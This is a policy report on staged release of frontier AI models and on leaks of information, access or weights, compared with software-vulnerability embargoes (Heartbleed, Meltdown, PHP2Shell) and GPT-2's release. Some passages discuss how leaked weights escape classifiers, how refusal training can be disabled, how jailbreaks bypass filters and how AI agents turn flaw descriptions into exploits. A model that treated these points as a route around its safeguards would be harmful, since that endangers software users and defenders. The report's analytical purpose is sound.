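# Unplanned disclosure of frontier AI models and its effect on staged release

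## What staged release is and what can slip out early

Staged release means giving an AI model to successively larger groups of people and completing testing and safeguards between the steps. Developers use it mostly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because a model that can find software security flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. The first well-known case was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in four sizes over nine months in 2019. A recent one is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to a limited set of partners in April 2026. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes the time between stages as time for work that lowers risk, such as watching for malicious users and researching possible harms.

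Sometimes a draft announcement, a working login or the model file itself gets out before the developer has finished preparing the model for release. The damage depends on which of these got out and how much preparation was left.

### From training to general release

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Developers save snapshots of the weights during training and can start testing them before training ends. The most important tests for staged release are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, especially where an ability could cause serious harm. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports that the company ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots and on a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, because refusals would otherwise hide the model's capabilities. A developer therefore holds several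 versions of a model at once, some of them more dangerous than the one it plans to release.

The developer's own staff are usually the first to use the model for real work. This internal deployment can be temporary or permanent, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out. It carries its own risks because the model may write code and act on the company's machines. Mythos Preview was the first model for which Anthropic held a 24-hour review of alignment (roughly, whether a model acts as its developer intends) before allowing widespread internal use. OpenAI also required an alignment evaluation before internal use of GPT-6 Astra, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

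External evaluators, such as government institutes, nonprofits and contracted testers, come next, though their work often overlaps with the developer's own. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to several such groups to test for cyberattack skills, weapons risks, manipulation and loss of human control, and used their results in its risk assessment. Fortune (2026) reported that a June 2026 US executive order called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see powerful models up to 30 days before broader release.

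At a later stage, selected partners get the model for practical tasks. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme in which organisations that build or maintain critical software used Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own systems. Developers also warn defenders at this stage. Anthropic reported flaws that the model had found to the people who maintain the affected software. For many unpatched flaws, it published only a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that lets the company prove later what it knew without revealing it now.

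General release is supposed to wait until mitigations are in place. These are measures that lower the risk from the model, such as refusal training, filters against misuse, access limits and patches to outside software. At general release, the developer normally publishes a system card (Google calls it a model card), which reports the model's capabilities, test results and safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some rules also require a written justification for going ahead. Calling a model "ready" is a judgement that enough of the work is done, since the work continues after release. OpenAI (2026), for example, amended the system card for GPT-6 Astra twice in the month the model was released.

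Not every developer follows this order or publishes it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) counted seven developers that disclose their release stages, including Google, which describes moving from internal testing to trusted outside testers to a small portion of its users. The last step can be a closed-weight release, which lets people send requests to a model on servers that the developer or its partners control, or an open-weight release, which lets them download the parameters (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anything the developer hasn't finished before an open-weight release is very hard to add afterwards.

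### What the delay buys

Some of the time goes to slow measurements, including expert red teaming (specialists trying to get harmful help out of a model) and trials of how much a model helps people with a task. Anthropic had to run both on an earlier snapshot of Mythos Preview and relied on automated scores to argue that the final version was comparable. It also found oversights late in the process that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities. A shorter timetable leaves fewer chances to catch such errors.

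Safeguards also take time to build. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, to the general public. In the months between the two models, it had built classifiers, separate AI systems that detect risky requests and pass them to a weaker model. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours in a bug bounty without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that reliably defeats the safeguards, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks (*Path to Astra*, 2026). In its jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed cyber requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Some of that gain came from new training methods, and neither company has shown how much of its improvement depended on the extra time.

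The case for delay is strongest when other people need time to prepare. One developer's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists staged release "to prepare the external ecosystem" as a mitigation. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, called the available time an "adaptation buffer", which runs from when a frontier model first shows a dangerous ability until that ability is cheap and widespread. She argues that although the best models keep getting more expensive to train, the price of matching any fixed level of ability falls fast, so restrictions on that ability cannot hold for long. They are worth little unless defenders use the interval to improve security practices or build up disease monitoring.

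*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models a version of this argument as a game. A developer first decides who gets a new model and when. A defender and an attacker then race over each software flaw. The defender must detect the flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker needs only to detect the flaw and build an exploit, or derive one from a patch that has already shipped. Each attempt succeeds with a probability that depends on the player's model.

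With equal access to a model, the defender is still slower than the attacker because it has more steps to complete. Suppose each attempt at detecting, building or testing succeeds half the time, and shipping always works. On average, the attacker has a working exploit after four rounds and the defender ships a fix after seven. If both sides have a perfect model, the attacker needs two rounds and the defender four. If only the defender has it, both take four on average. Landolt and colleagues concluded that the gap between the two sides' capabilities matters, and that a capability both sides share does not protect the defender. Early access for defenders creates a gap, whereas public release gives both sides the new model and withholding it from everyone leaves both with the old one. The developer then weighs the protection against the drawbacks of delaying public release.

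The model is a simplification. Its attacker only wants to cause damage, its defender can see everything the attacker does, and its capability figures come from a panel of language models prompted to act as forecasters. But its central assumption, that defence takes more steps than attack, matches the experience of Anthropic's partners. By June 2026 they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said the bottleneck was now verifying, disclosing and patching them. Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. Only three months later, OpenAI judged Astra able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems, which suggests that defenders should plan for the short end of that range.

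### What the delay costs

Staged release makes people who would use a model for good purposes wait, and a cautious release can keep them waiting even after launch. Anthropic set up Fable 5 to send most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model, accepting that this would block harmless work. The Next Web reported that OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to hinder legitimate users, including security staff, who have long complained about how often AI models refuse requests.

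Staging also makes the developer choose which defenders get access first. Project Glasswing began with roughly 50 partners and added about 150 in June, while Anthropic estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. Those left out face the same future attackers with less time to prepare. Staging also concentrates power, a concern Solaiman raised about closed models in general. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* added that holding back a valuable model makes its weights more attractive to thieves. Each new group of testers or partners also brings more accounts and more people who could accidentally disclose something.

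Staged release also keeps information from outsiders. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024) lists reproducible research, outside audits and the discovery of bugs among the benefits of openness, and a restricted release delays much of this. Many Glasswing partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the public announcement. *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* objects that they had the model well before the company published its risk analysis. Anthropic also redacted parts of its public risk report, some to prevent misuse and some to protect commercial secrets, and readers cannot tell which reason applies to a given redaction.

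Some critics think the delay is too short to matter much. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute put the gap between frontier and publicly available capabilities at a few months at most and concluded that resilience should be the priority. Toner would agree about resilience. The disagreement is over how useful a few months are, which depends on whether defenders can use the time. A month is useful to a software company with a list of flaws and engineers to fix them, but much less useful to a water utility that replaces its equipment every ten years.

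### Information, access and weights

Unplanned disclosures fall into three kinds. In an information leak, facts about an unreleased model become public, but nobody new can use it. In an access leak, people the developer has not approved can use the model, but it still runs on servers that the developer or its partners control. In a weight leak, someone copies the trained parameters, so others can run and alter the model without the developer.

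| | Can the developer reverse it? | Who gains what | Preparation it defeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information leak | No, but the model stays where it was | Rivals, investors and the public learn what exists or is coming | The planned timing of announcements and warnings |
| Access leak | Largely: it can close accounts and block users, though they keep what they produced | Unapproved users get the model's abilities for as long as access lasts | Limits on who may use the model, and any safeguards missing from that version |
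| Weight leak | No | Anyone with a copy and enough hardware gets lasting use | Access limits, monitoring and filters on the developer's servers, and the defenders' head start |

An information leak is usually the least harmful of the three because knowing that a model can break into computers does not enable anyone to do so. Weeks before Astra's release, while evaluation was still under way, OpenAI chose to disclose in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyberattack abilities in the model. Rivals do learn something from such news. In *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?*, Adler (2025) treated the announcement of a powerful model as a sign that similar ones are close behind; the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable reasoning model four months after OpenAI previewed its own. The harm also depends on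 what leaks. A leaked training recipe can help others build a similar model, and a leaked list of unpatched flaws would be useful to attackers at once, even without the model that found them.

After an access leak, the developer can still revoke access, limit the rate of requests and read the logs, all of which Solaiman counted as advantages of keeping a model on one's own servers. She also warned that approved users may share credentials or let others watch their screens, which is hard to detect. Closing the account does not retrieve an exploit already written, or answers that a competitor has collected to train its own model. The risk also depends on which version the outsider reached. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave to vetted security organisations, is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, so a stolen partner login could be more useful to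 an attacker than an ordinary account.

Leaked weights would come without most of a model's protections. Fable 5's classifiers, for example, are separate systems, so a copy of the model's weights would not include them. Refusal training is part of the weights, but people who have a downloadable model can weaken or disable its safety controls, and the developer has difficulty tracking what they do. The largest models do not run on consumer machines, which limits who can use a leaked copy. Any further protection has to come from outside the model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about models that are deliberately released openly, arguing that even the strongest safeguards cannot remove every threat, so societies have to strengthen their defences and their ability to detect misuse.

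### Remaining preparation time

A simple measure shows how much of the schedule was still to run when something came out. Let R be the date by which the developer planned to finish evaluation and mitigation, and D the date of the unplanned disclosure. Then

remaining preparation time = max(0, R − D),

counted in days. If the disclosure comes after the planned date, the result is zero. R has to be the date planned *before* the disclosure; otherwise a developer that postponed its release in response would appear to have had more time left when the leak happened.

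In a hypothetical case, a developer's model has found 600 flaws in widely used software. The software makers fix ten a day, and the developer plans to be ready on day 60. Something leaks at the end of day 40, with 20 days of preparation left and 200 flaws still open.

If the leak is a blog post describing the model, nobody outside the approved group can use the model during those 20 days, and the software makers fix the last flaw on day 60 as planned. If intruders get in with a stolen login that the developer shuts off after three days, they have the model while 200, then 190, then 180 flaws are open. That adds up to 570 "flaw-days", where a flaw-day is one flaw open for one day. If the weights leak, the exposure lasts the full 20 days and adds up to 200 + 190 + … + 10 = 2,100 flaw-days.

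The figure is 20 days each time, but most of the work planned for those days can continue undisturbed after the blog post leaks, while after the weights leak it comes too late. Even 2,100 understates the problem with the weights, because the filters due on day 60 will never reach the stolen copies, and the holders can search for flaws that nobody has found yet. Patches protect only the users who install them, which prolongs the exposure. The number of days is therefore useful for comparing leaks of the same kind but misleading for comparing different kinds.

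To establish what a leak changed, we can ask whether it altered the release plan and whether it enabled anyone to do more than they could before. Answering the first question takes evidence of a plan from before the leak and a reason to connect the later change to the leak, because schedules also slip for other reasons. For example, an OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Astra was some weeks late because of a pause after a security incident at another company and extra safety work, with no leak involved. Answering the second takes a comparison with the tools people already had, since a leaked model that performs no better than one on public sale adds little. The two answers can differ. A company may rush out an announcement after a leak that gave nobody any new ability, or keep to its timetable while intruders are using the model.

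## Embargo rules in software security, science and securities law, and what happens when they break

Other fields have long had to decide what to do when news gets out before its release date. Software security is the closest match for AI models, because details of a flaw help attackers as well as defenders and because researchers have measured what follows a disclosure. Science publishers and securities regulators have the simpler problem of some people getting the news before others.

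### Deadlines for software flaws

Coordinated vulnerability disclosure starts when someone finds a flaw and privately reports it to the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software). A finder who cannot reach the vendor, or who faces many vendors at once, can go to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which has done this work since 1988. CERT/CC checks each report and, according to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, turns down some valid ones because they are minor or because it lacks time. The vendor reproduces the flaw, writes and tests a fix, and prepares an advisory for users. The flaw also gets a CVE identifier, a catalogue number that lets people refer to it without describing it. CERT/CC's *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* summarizes the process as repeatedly asking what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing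 left to do and no one left to tell.

The embargo needs an end date, or a slow vendor could extend it indefinitely. CERT/CC (2000) announced that from 9 October of that year it would publish flaws 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* keeps this rule, but the date can move earlier or later if there are active attacks, if the threat is especially serious or trivial, or if the flaw requires changing an established standard. Vendors can also negotiate the date.

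Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw. If a fix reaches users within that time, the team publishes its report 30 days after the fix (Google Project Zero, 2019). The team's public list, *Reporting Transparency*, includes a flaw reported to Apple on 30 October 2026, with a deadline of 28 January 2027. If Apple shipped a fix on 20 December, the report would come out on 19 January, while a fix on 20 January would delay it until 19 February. If Apple shipped no fix by 28 January, the report would come out that day.

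In July 2025 Project Zero, a leading security team, began a trial of early notices. About a week after reporting a flaw, and about twelve weeks before its deadline, the team now announces that it has made the report. The notice names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline but leaves out the technical details, according to Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). Willis (2025), writing for the team, explained that a chip maker's fix doesn't protect a phone's owner until the phone maker builds it into an update and the owner installs it. The notice alerts companies further down that chain, such as the phone maker. A Google spokesperson told iTNews that the week was not a strict limit, and the trial was still running in November 2026.

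Linux distributions, the organisations that package the Linux operating system for users, work much faster. Their private mailing list allows embargoes of at most 14 days, preferably fewer than seven, according to Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*. This period starts with the first message to the list, even if nobody has a fix yet. People who report flaws in the Linux kernel must therefore contact the kernel's own security team first and wait for a fix before writing to the list.

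The international standard for vendors, ISO/IEC 29147, describes how to receive reports and publish advisories but sets no time limit in days. FIRST, a worldwide association of security response teams, wrote further guidance because the standard covers only the basics and many flaws affect dozens of companies at once. FIRST's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination* (2016), a draft, includes one scenario in which limited information becomes public before a fix is ready, and another in which a flaw is made public or exploited before the vendor knows about it. HackerOne's summary of the 2020 edition lists six principles, including a quick response to early disclosure.

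| | Normal limit on silence | Once the secret is out |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | May publish sooner on significant evidence of attacks |
| Project Zero | 90 days, or 30 days after a timely fix | Shortens the deadline to seven days if attackers already use the flaw |
| Linux distributions list | 14 days | Reports go to a public list instead |
| ISO/IEC 29147 | None | Leaves the timing to the vendor and the finder |
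| FIRST | None | Respond quickly, with scenarios for each kind of early disclosure |

CERT/CC does not name leaks among its exceptions, so when a flaw has leaked but nobody has yet exploited it, the people involved have to judge whether to publish early. The Linux distributions have the clearest rule, which is that anything already public no longer belongs on a private list.

### Heartbleed and Meltdown

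Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites used to encrypt traffic. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys. Neel Mehta of Google found it in March 2014, and Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April. According to a timeline that the journalist Ben Grubb compiled for *The Sydney Morning Herald*, the internet company CloudFlare had also heard by then, while Yahoo and Amazon Web Services got no advance notice. OpenSSL planned to publish on 9 April, but then the Finnish company Codenomicon independently reported the same flaw. OpenSSL decided that two discoveries so close together made waiting riskier, and it published on 7 April, two days early.

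Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, estimated that between 24% and 55% of popular encrypted websites had been vulnerable. They searched stored network traffic and found no sign of attacks before the bug was disclosed. Attempts began less than a day after disclosure and eventually came from almost 700 sources. Sites outside the embargo learned of the bug at the same time as the attackers and had less than a day to prepare, whereas CloudFlare, which was inside it, had been able to patch a week earlier.

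Meltdown and Spectre were processor flaws that could let one program read another's secrets. Project Zero reported them to chip makers on 1 June 2017, and the companies eventually agreed to publish on 9 January 2018. But Linux developers work in public, and outsiders noticed them rushing through a large change to how the system protects its memory, even though it slowed computers down. A comment by an AMD engineer gave them a clue to the reason. The Register reported a serious Intel flaw on 2 January, and Google and the others published the next day, six days early. Google said press reports and growing speculation had raised the risk of attack.

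In this case, the repair work revealed the flaws without anyone breaking the embargo. Solar Designer (2023), in *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, conceded that 14 days might not be enough for processor flaws of this kind, and was glad that almost none had come to the Linux list. The early publication also left smaller cloud companies unprepared because nobody had told them about the flaws, although no public report emerged of attackers using the flaws in those six days.

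### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language that runs on roughly 70% of websites. Two flaws in it, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in. In the more direct one, a request reaches PHP's memory limit while PHP is still building internal data, and PHP leaves that data half-built and later treats it as valid. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) traces the discovery to 2024, when a developer noticed the memory problem while fixing something else. Nobody could find a way to exploit it, and every proposed fix risked breaking existing software or creating new weaknesses. The security team, which decided by consensus, couldn't agree on a fix, and the work stalled repeatedly over months.

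Researchers working with AI then got much further in under two weeks. The security firm Calif began auditing PHP on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme and reported a way to run code remotely on 11 August. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and the security company Wiz added another line of attack on 24 August. The PHP project aimed to publish on 22 October, 72 days after the first report, longer than CERT/CC's usual limit but shorter than Project Zero's. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) describes how the project worked in the meantime to get fixes to the largest web hosts.

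Around 15:00 UTC on 20 October, the two CVE identifiers began circulating online. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), they came with a wrong release time and a severity score of 10.0 (the true score was 9.2). Proof-of-concept material (code or notes meant to demonstrate an attack) also circulated. The Foundation moved the release to 21 October, and had found no working exploit by the time it released the fixes. A joint statement by the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, reported in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026), put the release at 13:40 UTC, just under 23 hours after the identifiers surfaced.

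The fixes came out as source code, which many operators could not install until someone packaged it for their systems. A volunteer, Ondřej Surý, did this for some of them. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the update and how to tell that it had worked. Dutch and Finnish government bodies took websites offline rather than wait, according to Tredger's *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (2026), and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services.

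The internet company Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the next day. Constantin (2026) reported these figures in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, along with statements from German, Dutch and Japanese officials that they had seen no attempt succeed. Thomas Caspers of the German agency BSI said the planners had expected attackers to move much faster.

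By 26 October the Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had logged more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses. That morning brought the busiest hour so far, and 171 of the addresses had moved from probing to sending code. Adel Karimi of Perplexity recorded 35 successful break-ins on honeypots, decoy servers that Karimi had deliberately configured to favour the attacker. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no public report of a real victim. The security firm Unit 42 had linked an attack on a European government agency to PHP2Shell, then withdrew the link. The flaws were still dangerous, since another firm, Trail of Bits, had a private exploit that its chief executive said worked against standard configurations.

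The leak came two days before the target date and led the project to publish a day early. Its effect on attackers is harder to establish. Amazon had recorded an attempt on 17 October, three days before the identifiers circulated, so that leak cannot explain it. Whittaker thought skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. The leak may have contributed to other attempts before the announcement, but the big jump came after the project published, which it would have done a day later anyway. Tredger quoted a researcher at the security firm Check Point who said the leak was shortening the time to prepare, and the early release did shorten it. Nobody has shown that a particular server was compromised because of the leak.

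Check Point also reported that the flaws had affected 10% of organisations worldwide within days. Because officials had seen no successful attack, that figure is more plausible as a count of organisations that attackers had targeted. Whittaker judged that the embargo had largely held and that it was lucky the flaws were hard to exploit. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. A quiet outcome doesn't settle that question, because operators who shut down or patched on 21 October could not have known how hard the flaws would be to exploit.

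The fix was also incomplete. On 19 November the project patched seven more critical flaws, one of them left over from the PHP2Shell repair (Arghire, 2026, *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

### What disclosure does to patches and attacks

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Ashish Arora and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the website SecurityFocus to test one possible benefit of publishing a flaw, which is that vendors patch it sooner. They estimated that disclosure made a vendor almost two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. For example, if a vendor had a 2% chance of releasing a patch on any given day, disclosure would raise that to about 5% and cut the average wait from 50 days to 20. Vendors also patched severe flaws faster, and open-source projects were quicker than companies with closed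 software.

The data are from the early 2000s, when many vendors felt little pressure to fix vulnerabilities. A large vendor today may already be working as fast as it can, as the PHP team was from August 2026. In that case, early disclosure cannot speed up the patch much.

*Before We Knew It* (Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, 2012) searched records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software for malicious files that had exploited particular flaws before those flaws became public. It found 18 flaws that attackers had used in secret, for 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks on a flaw grew by as much as 100,000 times. Secrecy had kept the flaws from nearly everyone except a few capable attackers. The method misses attacks that left no recognisable file, and a sample of 18 is too small to show how common such secret use is.

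Patches can attract attacks too. Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang (2006) found that patching a previously unknown flaw set off a temporary spike in attacks on honeypots. This fits Cloudflare's counts and the race that Landolt and colleagues modelled, in which an attacker can work backwards from a patch to the flaw. A leak is therefore worst when it gives enough detail to exploit a flaw that has no patch, because it brings the extra attackers that Bilge and Dumitraş measured while users have nothing to install.

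AI could shorten the interval between disclosure and attack, and many people say it already has. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, wrote that Mythos had cut the time defenders have to patch from days to a few hours, but offered no measurement. The interval has been shrinking. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, put the average time from patch to first attack at 63 days for flaws exploited in 2018 and 2019, and at five days for those exploited in 2023. Most of that fall came before AI models could write serious exploits. The security company VulnCheck found that 32% of the exploited flaws it catalogued in the first half of 2025 were attacked on or before the day of disclosure, up from 24% in 2024. Those flaws include some that attackers found themselves, and the data do not show who used AI.

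Experiments isolate AI's part better, although they measure what a model can do in a test, not what criminals do with it. Richard Fang and colleagues (2024) tested agents built on GPT-4 on 15 known flaws. The agents exploited 87% of the flaws when given their published descriptions, but only 7% without them. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, which can find flaws without help, so the gap is probably much smaller today. But the result shows how a few paragraphs of leaked text could greatly help someone whose model cannot yet find the flaw on its own. In August 2025, the researchers Efi Weiss and Nahman Khayet reported an AI system that turned published flaws into working exploits in 10 to 15 minutes, for about a dollar each.

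PHP2Shell gave a mixed result. Matt Suiche's team at the security startup Tolmo built an exploit in less than a day. Yet five days after the patches, with the whole industry spending heavily on AI to work on the problem, Jake Knott of the security firm watchTowr answered "No" when asked whether attackers had a reliable exploit that worked indiscriminately. An exploit that works in a laboratory can take hours to build, but one that works across millions of differently configured servers takes much longer. Defenders need to know which kind a given statistic describes.

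### Proving knowledge without revealing it

Someone who keeps a flaw secret can use a cryptographic commitment to prove later that they knew about it. Robert Hooke used a similar method for the law of springs. He published it as an anagram in 1676 and gave the solution two years later, so that nobody could use the idea in the meantime or claim to have had it first.

The modern version uses a hash function H, which turns a text of any length into a short string. To commit to a report m, the author picks a long random number r and publishes

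c = H(r ‖ m),

where ‖ means that the two are joined end to end. When the flaw is fixed, the author publishes r and m, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with c. The commitment is binding, because nobody knows how to find a different text with the same hash. It also hides the report, because the hash cannot be run backwards.

The random number r guards against guessing. If the report said only "flaw in the file-sharing code of product X" and was hashed without r, an outsider could hash that sentence with the name of every product on the market until one result matched c. A report many pages long is hard to guess anyway, but if it leaks, keeping r secret also prevents whoever finds a copy from hashing it to confirm that it is genuine.

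Anthropic's hashes for the unpatched flaws that Mythos Preview found support the claim that the company had the reports on the day it announced the model. Until Anthropic reveals the reports, readers can't tell from the hashes whether the flaws are real or serious. An author could also hash many texts and later reveal only the flattering ones, so outsiders need to see the full list of hashes and which texts remain unrevealed. A hash also puts no pressure on the vendor, unlike Project Zero's early notice, which names the product and the deadline.

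The same method could settle what a developer had planned before a leak, a question that comes up after nearly every one. A company that hashed its release schedule and its list of unfinished tests could later show the planned date R without having revealed it in advance. It would then be much harder for the company to present a rushed launch as the original plan.

### Journals and stock markets

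Scientific journals send papers to reporters a few days early, on condition that nobody publishes a story before a set time. Reporters get time to read the paper and call other experts, and no outlet gains by rushing. When one outlet publishes early, the journal commonly lifts the embargo for all of them and may stop sending that outlet papers in advance. Holding the others to the original time would penalize them for following the rules and leave readers with a single, hurried account.

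*Nature* planned to publish the paper on Dolly, the cloned sheep, on 27 February 1997. The Observer ran the story on 23 February, saying that it had its own sources, and newspapers around the world followed at once. The research did not change, but the scientists and the journal lost control of how the public first heard about it.

US securities law has a stricter rule, Regulation FD, in force since October 2000. It applies when a listed company gives important unpublished information to people such as analysts, fund managers or shareholders likely to trade on it. If the disclosure is intentional, the company must tell the public at the same time. If it is accidental, the company must tell the public "promptly", meaning as soon as reasonably practicable. The deadline is 24 hours after a senior official learns of the disclosure or the start of the next trading day on the New York Stock Exchange,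 whichever is later.

If a finance chief realises at 18:00 on a Friday that a colleague let slip the quarter's earnings to an analyst that afternoon, the company must publish them by 9:30 on Monday at the latest. The limit is 24 hours or the next opening of the exchange, whichever is later. The deadline runs from when a senior official knows, or is reckless in not knowing, that the information was important and unpublished. Companies can share secrets with people who have expressly agreed to keep them and with advisers, such as lawyers, who owe them a duty of confidence.

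Unlike most embargo agreements, the regulation sets a deadline that runs from a defined event and that the company cannot extend for its own convenience. It works because the damage can be repaired safely by giving everyone the same information.

### How far the analogy goes

Most of this also applies when information about an AI model leaks, such as through a draft announcement on an open web page, because the unfairness is that a few people know what others do not. The developer can confirm the facts to everyone, as a journal or a listed company would. If it says nothing, reporters and investors will have only the leaked version, which may be wrong, as the severity score for PHP2Shell was.

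After an access leak or a weight leak, giving everyone the model because a few intruders have it would be fair in the sense of Regulation FD, but it would multiply the number of possible attackers while defenders were still unprepared. OpenSSL and the PHP project could respond to an early disclosure by publishing early because they were publishing the fix. The equivalent for an AI developer is to issue warnings, patch other people's software and give defenders access earlier than planned, while keeping the model's release on schedule or delaying it.

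A patch also has no exact counterpart in a model. Once a server's owner installs a complete fix, the flaw no longer matters on that server. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that the repair was incomplete and that many servers run versions too old for regular updates. Those problems slow the process, but the number of vulnerable machines does fall. A model's ability to find flaws, however, applies to all software, including software that nobody has written yet.

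For a model on the developer's own servers, new filters come fairly close to a patch. They are better in one respect, because the developer can install them for every user at once, which the PHP project could never do. Jailbreaks may still get around the filters, and they have no effect on copied weights.

Software security also divides the work between parties who can check on each other. With PHP2Shell, Calif, OpenAI and Wiz found the flaws, the PHP project fixed them, and web hosts and site owners needed the fix. The finders could eventually publish without the vendor's consent, and the result of Arora and colleagues suggests that publication makes vendors hurry. An AI developer that discovers a dangerous ability in its own model is both finder and vendor, and it also profits from selling that ability. It sets the release date and can move it earlier or later. It may gain publicity from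 announcing that the model is dangerous and revenue from deciding that it is safe. No outside body holds it to a 45-day deadline, and external evaluators usually see the model on terms the developer has accepted.

It is also unclear what such a deadline would require developers to publish. CERT/CC can threaten to publish a flaw because users who know about it can protect themselves even without a patch, for instance by turning off the affected feature, but publishing a model's weights would protect nobody. An outside body could reasonably set a deadline for publishing test results and known risks, which the developer could meet without releasing the model.

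Secrets in both fields also tend not to last. Google and Codenomicon found Heartbleed within weeks of each other, after it had been in the code for two years, and Calif and OpenAI reported the root cause of PHP2Shell on the same day. When several groups search the same code with similar tools, the first finder's head start may be short even if nothing leaks. AI developers also compete using similar methods, so a plan that depends on nobody else having the capability needs an end date, even if the developer keeps its own secrets.

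## Model weights that escaped, 2019 to 2024

GPT-2 was an early test of how long a developer can hold back a capability that others can also build. The model continues a piece of text by repeatedly predicting the next word, and it did this well enough that OpenAI worried about fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full model and release a much smaller one as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

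### Nine months with GPT-2

OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) that larger versions tend to write more coherent text, so releasing the smaller ones first let the company study each size before deciding on the next. Four outside research groups also worked with GPT-2 under agreements with the company.

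One of these groups, at Cornell University, tested whether readers believed the model's fake news. Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain had GPT-2 continue a real *New York Times* article and picked the best three or four of every 20 attempts. Readers found the stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and those from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, close to the rate for genuine articles. A second study, without hand-picking, found a smaller difference between the two largest versions than between the 355-million and 774-million ones, so the last step of the release looked less risky than the one before it.

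Researchers at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing. It soon produced text consistent with each ideology, and an existing detector was much worse at recognising that text as machine-made.

OpenAI also tested ways to detect GPT-2's writing. On an equal mix of human and machine texts, where guessing would score 50%, a simple classifier was right 88% of the time for the smallest version of the model and 74% for the largest. A stronger detector reached about 95% on the largest version, and OpenAI published its code. But suppose only 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website come from GPT-2, and the detector errs equally often on both kinds of text. It would catch 95 machine posts but also flag 495 human ones, so more than four in five of its flags would be wrong. Solaiman and colleagues expected websites to need other clues as well, such as how quickly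 an account writes.

The company also monitored online forums with a history of spreading disinformation. People there discussed misusing GPT-2, apparently because of the press coverage in February, but they showed little technical understanding, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI saw nobody progress from discussion to working tools, though it warned that governments and skilled criminals are hard to observe. It had released only the smaller versions during those months, so it could not tell from the forums what an immediate full release would have led to.

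Outsiders built a comparable model before OpenAI finished its staged release of GPT-2. In August 2019, soon after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version, two master's students at Brown University published the weights of their own 1.5-billion-parameter model. They had no previous experience in language modelling. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues valued the cloud computing, which Google provided, at about $50,000. The students adapted published code from a similar model and rebuilt the training data from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. On most datasets, their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's model of the same size.

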